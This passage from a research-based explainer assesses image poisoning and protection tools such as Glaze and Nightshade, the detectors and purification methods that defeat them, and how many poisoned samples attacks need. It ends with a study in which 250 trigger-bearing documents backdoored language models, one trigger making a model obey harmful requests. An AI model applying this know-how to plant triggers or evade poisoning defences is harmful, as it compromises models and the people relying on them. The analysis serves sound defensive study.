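| Protected, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% |
| Protected, then shrunk from 1,080 to 512 pixels per side | 42.8% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 80 | 45.5% |

JPEG compression undid about 61% of the difference that *Glaze* had made, and shrinking the images undid about 53%. The compression figure may also include some loss from shrinking, since the team prepared the JPEG files at 1,080 pixels per side and trained all the models at 512.

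These percentages are less certain than they look. When a model's results varied in quality, the team generated up to 25 images per prompt and picked the best three by hand, which could make the protection look weaker than it would to someone who took the first image. All four artists are historical, and the *Glaze* team warns that the tool works less well on styles the base model already knows, such as Van Gogh's. For Van Gogh, people selected images from the compressed training set more often than those from the originals (68.5% against 54.4%), a difference that compression alone is unlikely to explain. The team also simulated Instagram's processing instead of passing the training images through the platform.

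There is less evidence for *Nightshade*. Shan and colleagues cropped their pictures to 512 by 512 pixels before computing the perturbations, so their success rates don't show what happens when a trainer shrinks a large poisoned file. The *Nightshade* chapter of Shan's dissertation has no figure on resizing or compression. There seems to be no published experiment in which someone uploaded *Nightshade* images to a real platform, downloaded them and trained a model on the result.

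The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists to do any resizing before running the tool, to maximise its effect. It allows JPEG compression afterwards, so the developers evidently expect the poison to survive it, but the guide gives no measurements. Artists can choose a higher intensity, which makes the poison stronger and usually more visible.

The advice to resize first is sound, because an artist who posts a picture close to the training size avoids most of the later shrinking. But the artist can't control what happens at smaller training sizes. A noise-like perturbation made for a picture 1,024 pixels wide would keep only a sixteenth of its energy at 256. *Nightshade* may do better, since it limits changes by LPIPS instead of capping the change to each pixel, which allows coarser patterns.

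## Can trainers detect or remove the changes?

Resizing and compression weaken a perturbation by accident. A trainer who suspects poison can also search for it, then discard the affected images or try to repair them. The filters that trainers use on ordinary web data are bad at finding poisoned images, but detectors trained on a poisoning tool's output are far better at it.

### General filters

Shan and colleagues tested *Nightshade* against several checks that a trainer might try. They made 300 poisoned images for each targeted concept and assumed the trainer knew how the tool worked and had the surrogate model. They allowed the detectors to wrongly flag 10% of clean images.

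To detect poisoned images, a trainer can compute a clean model's loss on every image-caption pair and discard the pairs with the highest loss. A poisoned image should produce a high loss because its features don't fit its caption. The trainer can also score how well each image matches its caption, as LAION's CLIP filter does, or compute the gradient each image would produce and flag the images with unusual gradients. Another option, which doesn't require detection, is to replace every caption with one from a captioning model.

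| Check | Poisoned images found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | 73% | under 5 points |
| Image-caption match | 47% | 63% | under 4 points |
| Unusual gradients | under 32% | – | – |
| New captions for all images | – | – | under 6 points |
| Image-caption match, dirty-label poison | 89% | 91% | – |

The loss filter left 159 of the 300 poisoned images, which was more than enough for the attack. It misses so many because web data contains many clean image-caption pairs with a high loss, such as those with strange pictures or vague captions. Shan and colleagues add that these pairs help a generator handle unusual requests, so discarding them would probably hurt the model.

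The caption filter catches most dirty-label poison but less than half of *Nightshade*'s. Shan and colleagues think this is because a matching model, which learns to connect pictures with text, relies mostly on a picture's general content, while a generator's encoder learns to rebuild the picture and has to keep fine detail. A perturbation aimed at the encoder therefore has little effect on the matching model, though enough that the filter flagged poisoned images almost five times as often as clean ones. A matching model customised to respond to the perturbations might work better, but Shan and colleagues left that for future work.

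Recaptioning fails for the same reason, since the captioning model usually still recognises the dog.

A trainer could also watch for concepts that suddenly become more common. To see how much concept frequencies vary without any poison, Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 image-text pairs from LAION-5B. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned images usually changed a concept's frequency by less than 30%, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the poison would also flag many unpoisoned concepts.

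### What a 10% false alarm rate costs

LAION-Aesthetic holds 600 million pairs. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of clean images would discard about 60 million of them.

The precision figures in the table would also be far lower on a real web scrape. Together with the other figures, they imply that roughly a quarter to a half of the test images were poisoned. If 300 of LAION-Aesthetic's images were poisoned, the loss filter would flag 141 of them along with the 60 million clean ones, or about one poisoned image for every 425,000 clean ones.

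These filters miss more than half of the poison even when they wrongly flag a tenth of the clean data. The missed poison is the greater weakness. Losing a tenth of the data might be acceptable, since Tencent's team discarded more than half of its raw images for ordinary reasons of quality. A trainer who suspected a particular concept could also filter only the pairs whose captions mention it. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, or 600,000 pairs, so filtering those would produce about 60,000 false alarms.

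Removing the effects of poisoning after training is also difficult. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 images, then trained it further on 200,000 clean images. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

### Learning a tool's fingerprint

A general filter looks for side effects of poisoning, such as a high loss, which many clean images also have. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the perturbation itself. Anyone can download *Nightshade*, so a trainer can run it on pictures they already have. Subtracting the original from the altered version gives the exact perturbation. A network trained on enough of these pairs can learn what *Nightshade*'s changes look like and how they depend on the picture.

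LightShed's network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, training teaches the first half to suppress the picture's content and the second half to reproduce the perturbation. For an altered photograph of a dog, the output should be a map of the changes without the dog. The map for a clean photograph should be nearly blank.

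To decide which case it has, the software computes the map's Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the map's values that fall at level i. A completely blank map has an entropy of 0. If half the values are 0, a quarter are +4 and a quarter are −4, the entropy is 1.5. LightShed flags an image when the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the estimated perturbation, δ̂, from the image:

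x_clean = x − δ̂

Any error in the estimate stays in the picture, but the repair only has to bring the features back near those of an ordinary dog.

LightShed detected 99.98% of *Nightshade* images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It would miss about two in 10,000 poisoned images, while the loss filter would miss 5,300. The absence of false alarms matters even more for a large dataset, although a test can only show that they are rare. If a detector flags none of 10,000 clean images, its true false alarm rate could still be about 0.03%. In LAION-Aesthetic, that would be 180,000 false alarms, a negligible loss compared with 60 million.

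The method works because the changes follow a pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* ran LightShed on four versions of nine artworks, which were either clean or altered with *Glaze*, *Nightshade*, or both. It also studied the frequencies of the changes in a separate set of 42 pictures. The tools concentrated their changes along the same directions as the picture's own strongest patterns, whereas random noise spreads evenly. Images altered with both tools were easier to detect, so applying *Nightshade* and then *Glaze* for extra safety may help a detector.

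Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model can recognise images from several protection tools, including *Glaze*, so the method should cope with some variety. But it still needs examples to train on. LightShed learned from publicly available poisoned images, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. An attacker who writes their own software and keeps it private gives the trainer no such examples. A detector may still catch that software's perturbations if they resemble those of public tools, but the 99.98% figure applies only to *Nightshade*.

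Illustrators can't easily rely on the same secrecy, because their tool has to be simple to download and anyone who downloads it can make training pairs with it. The *Glaze* team at the University of Chicago keeps its source code private to make attacks harder, but this doesn't hide the tool's output. LightShed's developers also limit access to their code, sharing it only on request and for research, according to the project page.

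### Removing a perturbation without recognising it

A trainer can also purify images without knowing which tool altered them. Most purification methods rely on an image generator that has learned what ordinary pictures look like.

DiffPure adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. This works because the noise is much stronger than the perturbation. For example, if the perturbation changes each pixel by 4 grey levels and DiffPure adds random noise with a typical size of 25 grey levels, the noise hides the perturbation's effect on any single pixel. The diffusion model therefore fills in the fine detail with detail typical of similar images.

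Coarse changes are harder to remove. If the poisoner raised a block of 100 pixels by 4 levels, the noise averaged over the block is about 25/√100, or 2.5 levels. Because the change is larger than this, the model may keep it as part of the picture. Stronger noise would hide the change but also more of the real content. Patterns that survive resizing should therefore also be more resistant to purification.

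Noisy upscaling adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a diffusion model called an upscaler. The *Glaze* developers had tested their tool against a version that used JPEG compression instead of noise, and found that the protection survived. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) noticed that the upscaler had been trained on pictures with added random noise, and that it magnified the JPEG flaws instead of repairing them. When they replaced the compression with random noise, the upscaler removed both the noise and much of the protection.

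IMPRESS, published in 2023, uses the generator's encoder E and decoder D. They rebuild an ordinary picture almost unchanged. A protected picture comes back looking different, because its latent describes something other than what people see. IMPRESS therefore looks for a picture z that essentially minimises

‖z − D(E(z))‖² + α‖z − x‖²

where x is the protected picture. The first term favours pictures that the encoder and decoder can rebuild accurately, and the second keeps the result close to x. The number α sets the balance between them.

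### Glaze and the copying of styles

Researchers developed and tested most of these methods against *Glaze*, which addresses a different problem from *Nightshade*. Someone can imitate an illustrator by fine-tuning an existing generator on 10 to 20 of the illustrator's pictures. *Glaze* is designed to spoil that fine-tuning, and its developers assume that the illustrator has protected most or all of the pictures used.

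The software first chooses a target style that differs clearly from the illustrator's, but not so much that the changes would be easy to see. A style-transfer model then redraws the work in that style while keeping most of its composition. The software alters the original until its features resemble those of the redrawn version. For example, a person may still see a realistic charcoal portrait, though its features resemble those of an abstract painting. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures should associate the illustrator's name with the wrong style.

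Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in a user study. Mist also targets the encoder, whereas Anti-DreamBooth is designed to increase the error of the network that predicts the noise. The team took 18 protected pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, processed them with one of four methods (added noise, DiffPure, noisy upscaling, or their own extension of IMPRESS), and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them.

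They then generated images for ten prompts per artist. Five people judged each comparison between an image from a model trained on the purified pictures and one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. Some chose the better-looking image and others the one closer to the artist's style. People would choose the image from the model trained on purified pictures half the time if purification worked perfectly, and almost never if the protection worked perfectly.

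With noisy upscaling, people chose that image more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected the work. The figure was about the same for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). The more complicated extension of IMPRESS did no better than the simple methods.

*Glaze* was weaker than expected even without purification. People preferred about 30% of the images generated by models fine-tuned on its protected pictures, while the tool's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, such as the program library and settings. They made no attempt to defeat the protection and used a popular public script, and illustrators can't control which script other people use.

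When the team picked the best of the four methods for each image, the results beat those from unprotected work. This comparison favours purification, because the model trained on unprotected work got only one attempt, but it reflects what a determined imitator could do. The study is also limited by its judges, who were online workers with no particular knowledge of art, since most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. The protection varied a lot between artists. It held up best for those whose style the generator copied badly even from unprotected work, and who therefore needed it less.

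### The Glaze team's response

The *Glaze* team had already criticised IMPRESS because its evaluation relied on automatic scores and the method had little effect on work by artists who weren't already famous. Hönig and colleagues used human judges and work by contemporary artists to avoid both problems, and concluded that the main idea behind IMPRESS was sound.

In its reply to that study, the University of Chicago team confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of the protection from *Glaze* 1 and some from version 2.0. But the team argued that it also destroys part of the art. The upscaler has to estimate many pixels because of the added noise, so removing more of the protection also removes more of the style that an imitator wants to copy. In the team's tests, the damage was worst for faces, textured work and strong contrasts. The protection was easier to remove from flat colours and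 smooth shading.

This is a reasonable explanation for the differences between artists, but it doesn't overturn the user study. Participants compared the final images with images from unprotected work, so any loss of detail should already have counted against purification. The *Glaze* team also acknowledged that the upscaling code Hönig and colleagues shared produced better images than its own version.

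The Glaze team released *Glaze* 2.1 with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a purification network specifically on images from version 2.1 and reported promising results. Nasyrov and colleagues later tested the same version and found that ordinary JPEG compression undid more than half of its effect. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* now offers version 2.2, but the only improvement it lists is support for newer graphics cards.

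### Does purification also work on Nightshade?

The study by Hönig and colleagues doesn't show whether trainers can detect or remove *Nightshade*'s changes, because it involved neither *Nightshade* nor a poisoned base model. Its imitators fine-tuned on 18 pictures that were all protected, while *Nightshade* relies on a few hundred poisoned images mixed into a much larger set. Their success against another tool is therefore only indirect evidence about *Nightshade*.

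*Nightshade* should in one respect be easier to defeat than changes meant to prevent style imitation. An imitator needs brushwork and texture to survive purification, because they make up the style. A trainer teaching a generator what dogs look like can lose some detail in the fur, as long as the image has the features of a dog again. Poison aimed at an art style would be harder to defeat, because the trainer would need to keep the texture.

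*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It leaves the images as they are and replaces the generator's encoder with one designed so that small changes to the pixels cause only small changes to the latent. The new encoder rebuilds perturbed images well, unlike the standard Stable Diffusion encoder. In the most relevant test, the researchers fine-tuned a generator on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic, some of them poisoned with *Nightshade*. The attack's success rate stayed low as they increased the share of poisoned images and as they allowed larger perturbations.

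A trainer who used such an encoder wouldn't need to find the poison or process every picture separately. However, the denoising network depends on the encoder's latents, so changing the encoder of an existing generator means at least partly retraining that network. The test also doesn't show what would happen if a poisoner had the new encoder and optimised against it, which is a realistic possibility for an openly released model.

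### Using a few verified examples

*SAGE* covers attacks on classifiers where the trainer has no copy of the poisoner's software. It assumes that an expert has examined a handful of training images and confirmed some as clean and others as poisoned. The main tests on CIFAR-10 used 20 clean images, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

That is too few to train a detector in the usual way. SAGE therefore trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together in feature space. It then compares every unverified image with the 22 verified ones and computes

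ĝ = Σ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The software learns τ along with the network, and τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate the score. Suppose τ is 5 and there are three verified images, a poisoned one with a similarity of 0.9 and two clean ones with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The score is then about 0.82, so SAGE would remove the image, as it does any image that scores at least 0.5.

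On CIFAR-10, the SAGE defence found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test of the feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks. Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the budget. With SAGE, gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the other two attacks never succeeded.

SAGE removed only between about 770 and 1,000 of the 50,000 images, and a third to a half of these were clean. EPIC, an earlier defence that needs no verified examples, also kept gradient matching's success rate between 5% and 10%, but it removed about 20,000 images and caught only around 60 of the 500 poisoned ones.

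SAGE's effect on accuracy is less clear. In the gradient-matching tests, accuracy fell from about 95% without a defence to about 90% with SAGE. It fell by the same amount with another defence, Deep k-NN, which removed fewer than 250 images, so the lost data is unlikely to explain the whole drop. When the trainer reused an existing network, SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points.

SAGE was less thorough on TinyImageNet, where it found about half of the 250 poisoned images, but this still cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 30% to 10%. SAGE also cut the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

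Finding the verified examples may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. The same study found that five other defences, which rely on a supposedly clean reference set, stopped working when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One of them failed with a single poisoned image among 100.

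The choice of clean examples also matters. When the researchers picked these at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE needed about five verified poisoned images instead of two to find most of the poison, and it wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images. A balanced set is easy to assemble for ten classes, but a web scrape has thousands of concepts and no fixed classes, so it is much less clear what a balanced set would look like. For *Nightshade*, a trainer could at least make the poisoned examples with the public tool, as LightShed's developers did.

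### Limiting what any image can teach

Differential privacy is a general way to limit the influence of individual training examples without having to detect the poisoned ones. In its simplest form, a training procedure satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one image changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Trainers usually achieve this by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length and adding random noise to the total. Both steps slow training and tend to make the model less accurate.

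The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images grows. With k poisoned images, the poisoner's preferred outcome can become at most e^(kε) times as likely. If ε is 1, that limit is about 2.7 for one image, 22,000 for ten, and 2.7 × 10^43 for 100, which is too high to constrain the poisoner in practice.

A trainer could reduce ε to 0.01, so that 100 images together can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. But the guarantee also limits the influence of clean images, so the model can't learn much from 100 of them, and many concepts in a training set have few pictures. Differential privacy therefore works better against attacks that depend on one or two images than against those that use hundreds.

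### Who has to act first?

A perturbation is fixed once its maker posts the picture, while methods for removing it keep improving. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made this argument about photographs of faces in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), and Hönig and colleagues apply it to art. An illustrator has to choose a perturbation that will resist every removal method invented for as long as the picture is worth copying, because an imitator can save the file and wait for one that works.

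An illustrator can replace the pictures on their own website with versions protected by an updated tool, but the older versions may remain in an internet archive or on an imitator's computer. *Glaze* 2.1 did nothing for files protected with version 1 that people had already downloaded. Pictures that the illustrator posted before using the tool also make imitation easier.

The *Glaze* team accepts most of this, and its website warns that the tool is not a permanent solution. Hönig and colleagues argue that an unreliable tool can leave artists worse off, since they may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The *Glaze* team disagrees and compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It also argues that artists understand the risk and are willing to protect their work again after each update. Which side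 is right depends partly on whether artists would post less without the tool, which neither group measured.

The argument from timing is weaker when the poisoner wants to damage a model, because the changes only have to go unnoticed until training ends. A trainer who waits for better removal methods is safe from today's poison but has to do without new pictures until then. If the trainer goes ahead, a method that appears a year later can't repair the model people are already using. Shan and colleagues point out that current techniques for making a model forget particular data don't scale to large generators, so the trainer might have to return to an earlier version.

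### The price of cleaning a whole dataset

Shan and colleagues also reply that any defence has to work on millions or billions of images. SAGE takes four minutes to check 50,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. At that speed, 600 million would take roughly 800 hours, far less than the 150,000 hours they cite for training the first Stable Diffusion. But web pictures are much larger. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 256 times as many pixels as one from CIFAR-10, and if the time grew in proportion, checking 600 million of them would take roughly 205,000 hours. A detector that looked at only a small part of each picture could avoid most of that time.

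Regenerating every picture with a diffusion model would take more computation. Even at one second per picture, 600 million pictures would take about 167,000 hours. But a trainer with a good detector needs to purify only the images it flags, which makes removal practical too. Computing time is therefore a serious obstacle for small developers and for anyone purifying every image, but much less of one for a large company with a tool like LightShed.

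A company that finds poisoned images may delete them rather than repair them. If only a few thousand out of 600 million are poisoned, deletion is simpler and barely lowers the model's quality. Shan and colleagues count this as a success for *Nightshade*, which would then act as a "do-not-train" filter for illustrators who want their work left out.

This works only if trainers choose to delete protected pictures rather than clean them, and with LightShed they can do either. A trainer with billions of pictures has little reason to clean any particular one, but someone who wants to copy a particular illustrator needs the pictures that illustrator has protected, and has only a few dozen to clean.

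## How many poisoned images are needed?

Published attacks have poisoned anything from one image to an entire training set. The number needed depends mainly on what the poisoner wants to change and how much of the network the trainer retrains. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) altered all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 so that a network would learn almost nothing useful from them.

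The table gives each dose as a number of images, a share of the training set, and a share of the class or concept the poisoned images belong to.

| Study | What the trainer does | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of class or concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Trains only the final layer | 1 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 100% success |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Retrains all layers of a trained network | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | About 60% success |
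| Geiping and colleagues | Trains on ImageNet from scratch | 640 to 1,300 | 0.05% to 0.1% | Half to nearly all | 80% success at the lower dose |
| Shan and colleagues | Updates SDXL with 100,000 clean pairs | 100 | 0.1% | Half, for a word in 0.1% of captions | 85% success |
| Huang and colleagues | Trains on CIFAR-10 from scratch | 50,000 | 100% | 100% | Accuracy falls from 95% to 20% |

The poison makes up 0.1% of the training set or less in every row but the last, but supplying half of an ImageNet class is much harder than supplying a single picture of a dog.

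In tests of gradient matching, the poisoner also has an advantage that someone posting pictures on the web wouldn't have. The poisoner alters images already in the training set, so each poisoned image replaces a clean one. Xu and colleagues note that this is easier than adding poisoned images to an otherwise unchanged set. Altering 650 of 1,300 Labrador pictures halves the number of clean ones, which adding 650 poisoned pictures wouldn't do.

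### How success rises with the dose

Adding more poisoned images usually makes an attack more effective, but only up to a point. Xu and colleagues attacked two groups of dog pictures from CIFAR-10. Networks trained on clean data had recognised one group consistently throughout training and had often misclassified the other.

| Poisoned images out of 50,000 | Success on consistently recognised dogs | Success on often misclassified dogs |
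|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 66% |
| 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 375 | 96% | 100% |
| 500 | 96% | 99% |

Dogs are one of the easier classes to attack. For the ten pictures in CIFAR-10 that clean networks recognised most consistently, the attack's success rate peaked at 78% with 1,000 poisoned images and was slightly lower with 2,500 (half a class).

*Nightshade*'s success rate also levels off. On SDXL it succeeded 85% of the time with 100 poisoned images, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300. The extra images mainly increased the damage to other words. For concepts only loosely related to the poisoned one, the share of wrong images rose from 22% to 55%.

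A smaller number of poisoned images can spoil a generator's pictures without making it draw the wrong thing. Shan and colleagues asked people to rate generated images that still showed the right thing. The raters found only 40% of them usable when the training set contained 25 poisoned images, and only 20% when it contained 50.

### Images that teach a model nothing

The unlearnable examples method needs far more poisoned images because it is meant to stop a model from learning at all. Huang and colleagues add noise that makes an image's correct label trivially easy to predict. This lowers the network's loss on the image, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation raises it.

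An image with a loss near zero has almost no effect on training. Suppose a network gives a picture of a bird a 30% probability of being a bird. The loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and its gradient with respect to the bird score has size 0.7. If noise added to the picture raises the probability to 99%, the loss and the size of the gradient both fall to about 0.01. The picture then changes the network about a seventieth as much, so the network learns very little from it about what birds look like.

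To compute the noise, the software looks for

min over θ of [ min over δ of the average of L(F(x + δ, θ), y) ], with no pixel changed by more than 8 grey levels

Both the surrogate's parameters θ and the noise δ lower the same loss. The software trains the surrogate for a few steps, then adjusts the noise on every image, and repeats this until the surrogate makes very few errors. Each adjustment is

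x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇L))

where sign(∇L) makes every pixel move by the same amount α and the clipping enforces the budget.

The noise can differ for every image, or all images in a class can share one pattern. With a shared pattern, every bird picture carries the same faint marks, which predict the label better than feathers or beaks do. A network that relies on these marks fails on ordinary pictures, which lack them. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, individual noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95% to 20%, and shared noise reduced it to 16%.

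Most of this effect disappears when the training set includes some clean images. Huang and colleagues added noise, made separately for each image, to different shares of CIFAR-10. They then compared a network trained on all the images with one trained only on the clean ones.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with all images | Accuracy with the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
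| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

The noise still worked in the mixed sets. When 80% of the images were altered, adding those 40,000 images to the 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But the 10,000 clean images were enough to train a fairly good classifier.

### Why the clean images still work

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, explain this with the gradients of the two groups of images. Let u be the altered share of the training set, g_c the average gradient of the clean images, and g_u that of the altered ones. Each training step follows the weighted average of the two gradients. For a short step of size η, the loss on the clean images changes by about

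−η [ (1 − u)‖g_c‖² + u (g_c · g_u) ]

The second term describes how the altered images affect learning from the clean ones. It is zero if the two gradients are perpendicular, and Liu and colleagues found that they nearly are. Only the first term then remains, and it is negative unless training on the clean images has already finished. With 80% of the images altered, learning continues but more slowly, because each step improves the network's fit to the clean images a fifth as much as it would if every image were clean.

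The formula describes the loss on clean training images, so it can't predict accuracy on new images, which also depends on the number of clean training images. In the team's experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 80% of the images were altered. It dropped just as sharply for networks trained only on the remaining clean images, so the cause was a shortage of clean images. Adding 45,000 altered images improved accuracy less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

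The same paper describes a much faster way to produce unlearnable examples. The method uses a linear classifier as the surrogate and takes about 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 27 minutes for the method of Huang and colleagues and 15 hours for the slowest alternative tested. A ResNet-18 trained entirely on the resulting images reached only 13% accuracy. The faster method doesn't reduce the share of images that someone has to alter, a limitation that Liu and colleagues say all existing methods have.

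### Attempts to lower the dose

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. Their method raises the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, even the best classifier will get 30% of them wrong. The method estimates this error by comparing each image with similar ones and checking how mixed their labels are. It then adjusts the pixels to make the labels more mixed, which generally moves each image towards other classes.

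A network trained on CIFAR-10 with half the images altered this way reached 69.7% accuracy. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%, and adding images altered by earlier methods gave 92.5%. Adding the new images therefore lowered accuracy, which contradicts the theory of perpendicular gradients. Their gradients presumably point partly against those of the clean images.

This is a large improvement, but the "provable" part is weaker than the title suggests. The proof guarantees that the optimisation won't lower the estimated Bayes error of the images. It doesn't establish how far accuracy on ordinary pictures will fall. Half a training set is also much more than one person can supply to a web scrape.

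Other recent methods have had smaller effects in mixed sets. BAIT, which Li and colleagues designed for pretrained models, brought accuracy slightly below that of training on the clean images alone when 10% to 30% of the images were altered. At higher shares, the altered images improved accuracy slightly. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports that its method stays closest to the clean-only result at most shares. With either method, the trainer gains little or nothing from the altered images but can still train a good model on the clean ones.

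That may be enough for someone who only wants to protect their own pictures. When Huang and colleagues altered all the bird pictures in CIFAR-10 and no others, the network failed to recognise birds but classified the other animals and vehicles normally. They also altered every training photograph of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset with 10,525 others. The model recognised those 50 in 16% of new photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

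The altered faces belonged to less than 0.5% of the people in the set, so protecting a person doesn't require control of the whole dataset. It does seem to require control of nearly all the pictures of that person, as Miao and colleagues found with vision-language models. The protection also failed on a different task, judging whether two photographs showed the same person. The model still did well on the 50 people because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces.

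### Number or share?

Shan and colleagues tested how the number of poisoned images *Nightshade* needs changes with the amount of related clean data. They added clean images related to the target concept to the training data of their small generator, which they trained from scratch, and counted how many poisoned images the attack needed to succeed more than 90% of the time. That number rose linearly, averaging about 2% of the related clean images.

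The generator's original training set held an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept, which implies that about 45 poisoned images are needed. This estimate is probably a little low, since Shan and colleagues elsewhere report a success rate of only 70% to 80% with 50 poisoned images.

Large pretraining sets would need many more poisoned images if the same rule applies. The three pretrained generators in the study had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images, and 2% of that is about 20,000. This estimate extrapolates to more than 400 times as many clean images as the small generator started with, and the rule may not hold at that scale. It can't hold for very rare concepts either. A random sample of 100,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic would contain about 12 related to "alien", and 2% of 12 is less than one image.

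If the estimate of 20,000 images is roughly right, one illustrator couldn't poison a common concept in a model that a company trains from scratch on a huge dataset, though a large group of artists might. But about 100 images per concept were enough to poison a finished model during an update, because they competed only with the clean images in that update.

Their tests with mislabelled pictures support this explanation. The small generator needed 500 mislabelled pictures for a 77% success rate, and the pretrained ones needed 750 for 85%. With 1,000, the rate exceeded 90% for both. A model that had already learned a concept from hundreds of times as many clean pictures was only slightly harder to poison.

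An update of 100,000 pairs has only about 100 clean images for a word that appears in 0.1% of captions. Counting related words can raise that total considerably. "Portrait" appears in 0.17% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, but 3.28% of the pairs are related to it, which would be 3,280 pairs in an update of this size. Under the 2% rule, an attacker would still need only about 66 poisoned images.

The clean sets may have been even smaller. The paper's main text gives 100,000 pairs for the updates, but its appendix gives 50,000, which would leave 50 clean images for the word in the first example. The difference matters more when the poisoner attacks many concepts at once. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images, which is 20% of the combined training set if the update had 100,000 clean pairs and a third if it had 50,000.

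There is also a theoretical reason to expect the share to matter. Training settles where the gradients of the clean and poisoned images cancel out. If ε is the poisoned share, this means

(1 − ε) g_c + ε g_p = 0

where g_c and g_p are the average gradients of the two groups. Doubling the number of clean images without adding poison lowers ε and upsets the balance. Xu and colleagues use an earlier theorem of this kind to calculate a minimum share for attacks on single pictures in CIFAR-10. Their averages for different classes and wrong labels range from about 0.04% to 0.34%, or roughly 20 to 170 images. Each minimum applies only to one particular set of poisoned parameters, so an attack that leads to a different set might need fewer.

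If the attack instead needs a fixed number of images in the training set, the poisoner must post extra images to replace those the trainer's filters remove. We estimated earlier that about four in 1,000 average pictures survive, so getting 100 into the training set would mean posting about 25,000.

### The 250 documents

For some attacks, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the training set. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of four sizes from scratch, the largest on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

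Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The team also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

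The trigger probably explains the difference from *Nightshade*. A larger image dataset contains more clean pictures of dogs, which counteract *Nightshade*'s poison. But a phrase chosen by the attacker hardly ever appears in clean text, so a larger text dataset adds almost no clean examples to counteract the poison.

The closest experiment with images fits this explanation. Carlini and Terzis planted a visible patch in 300 of CLIP's training pictures, and it also worked about equally well in small and large training sets. Like the trigger phrase, the patch had no clean examples to compete with. Neither experiment shows that 250 imperceptibly altered photographs could change what a generator of any size draws for a common word. An illustrator's unusual name may be closer to the trigger phrase, since the only clean pictures that compete with the poison are the illustrator's own earlier works.

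### Later training on clean images

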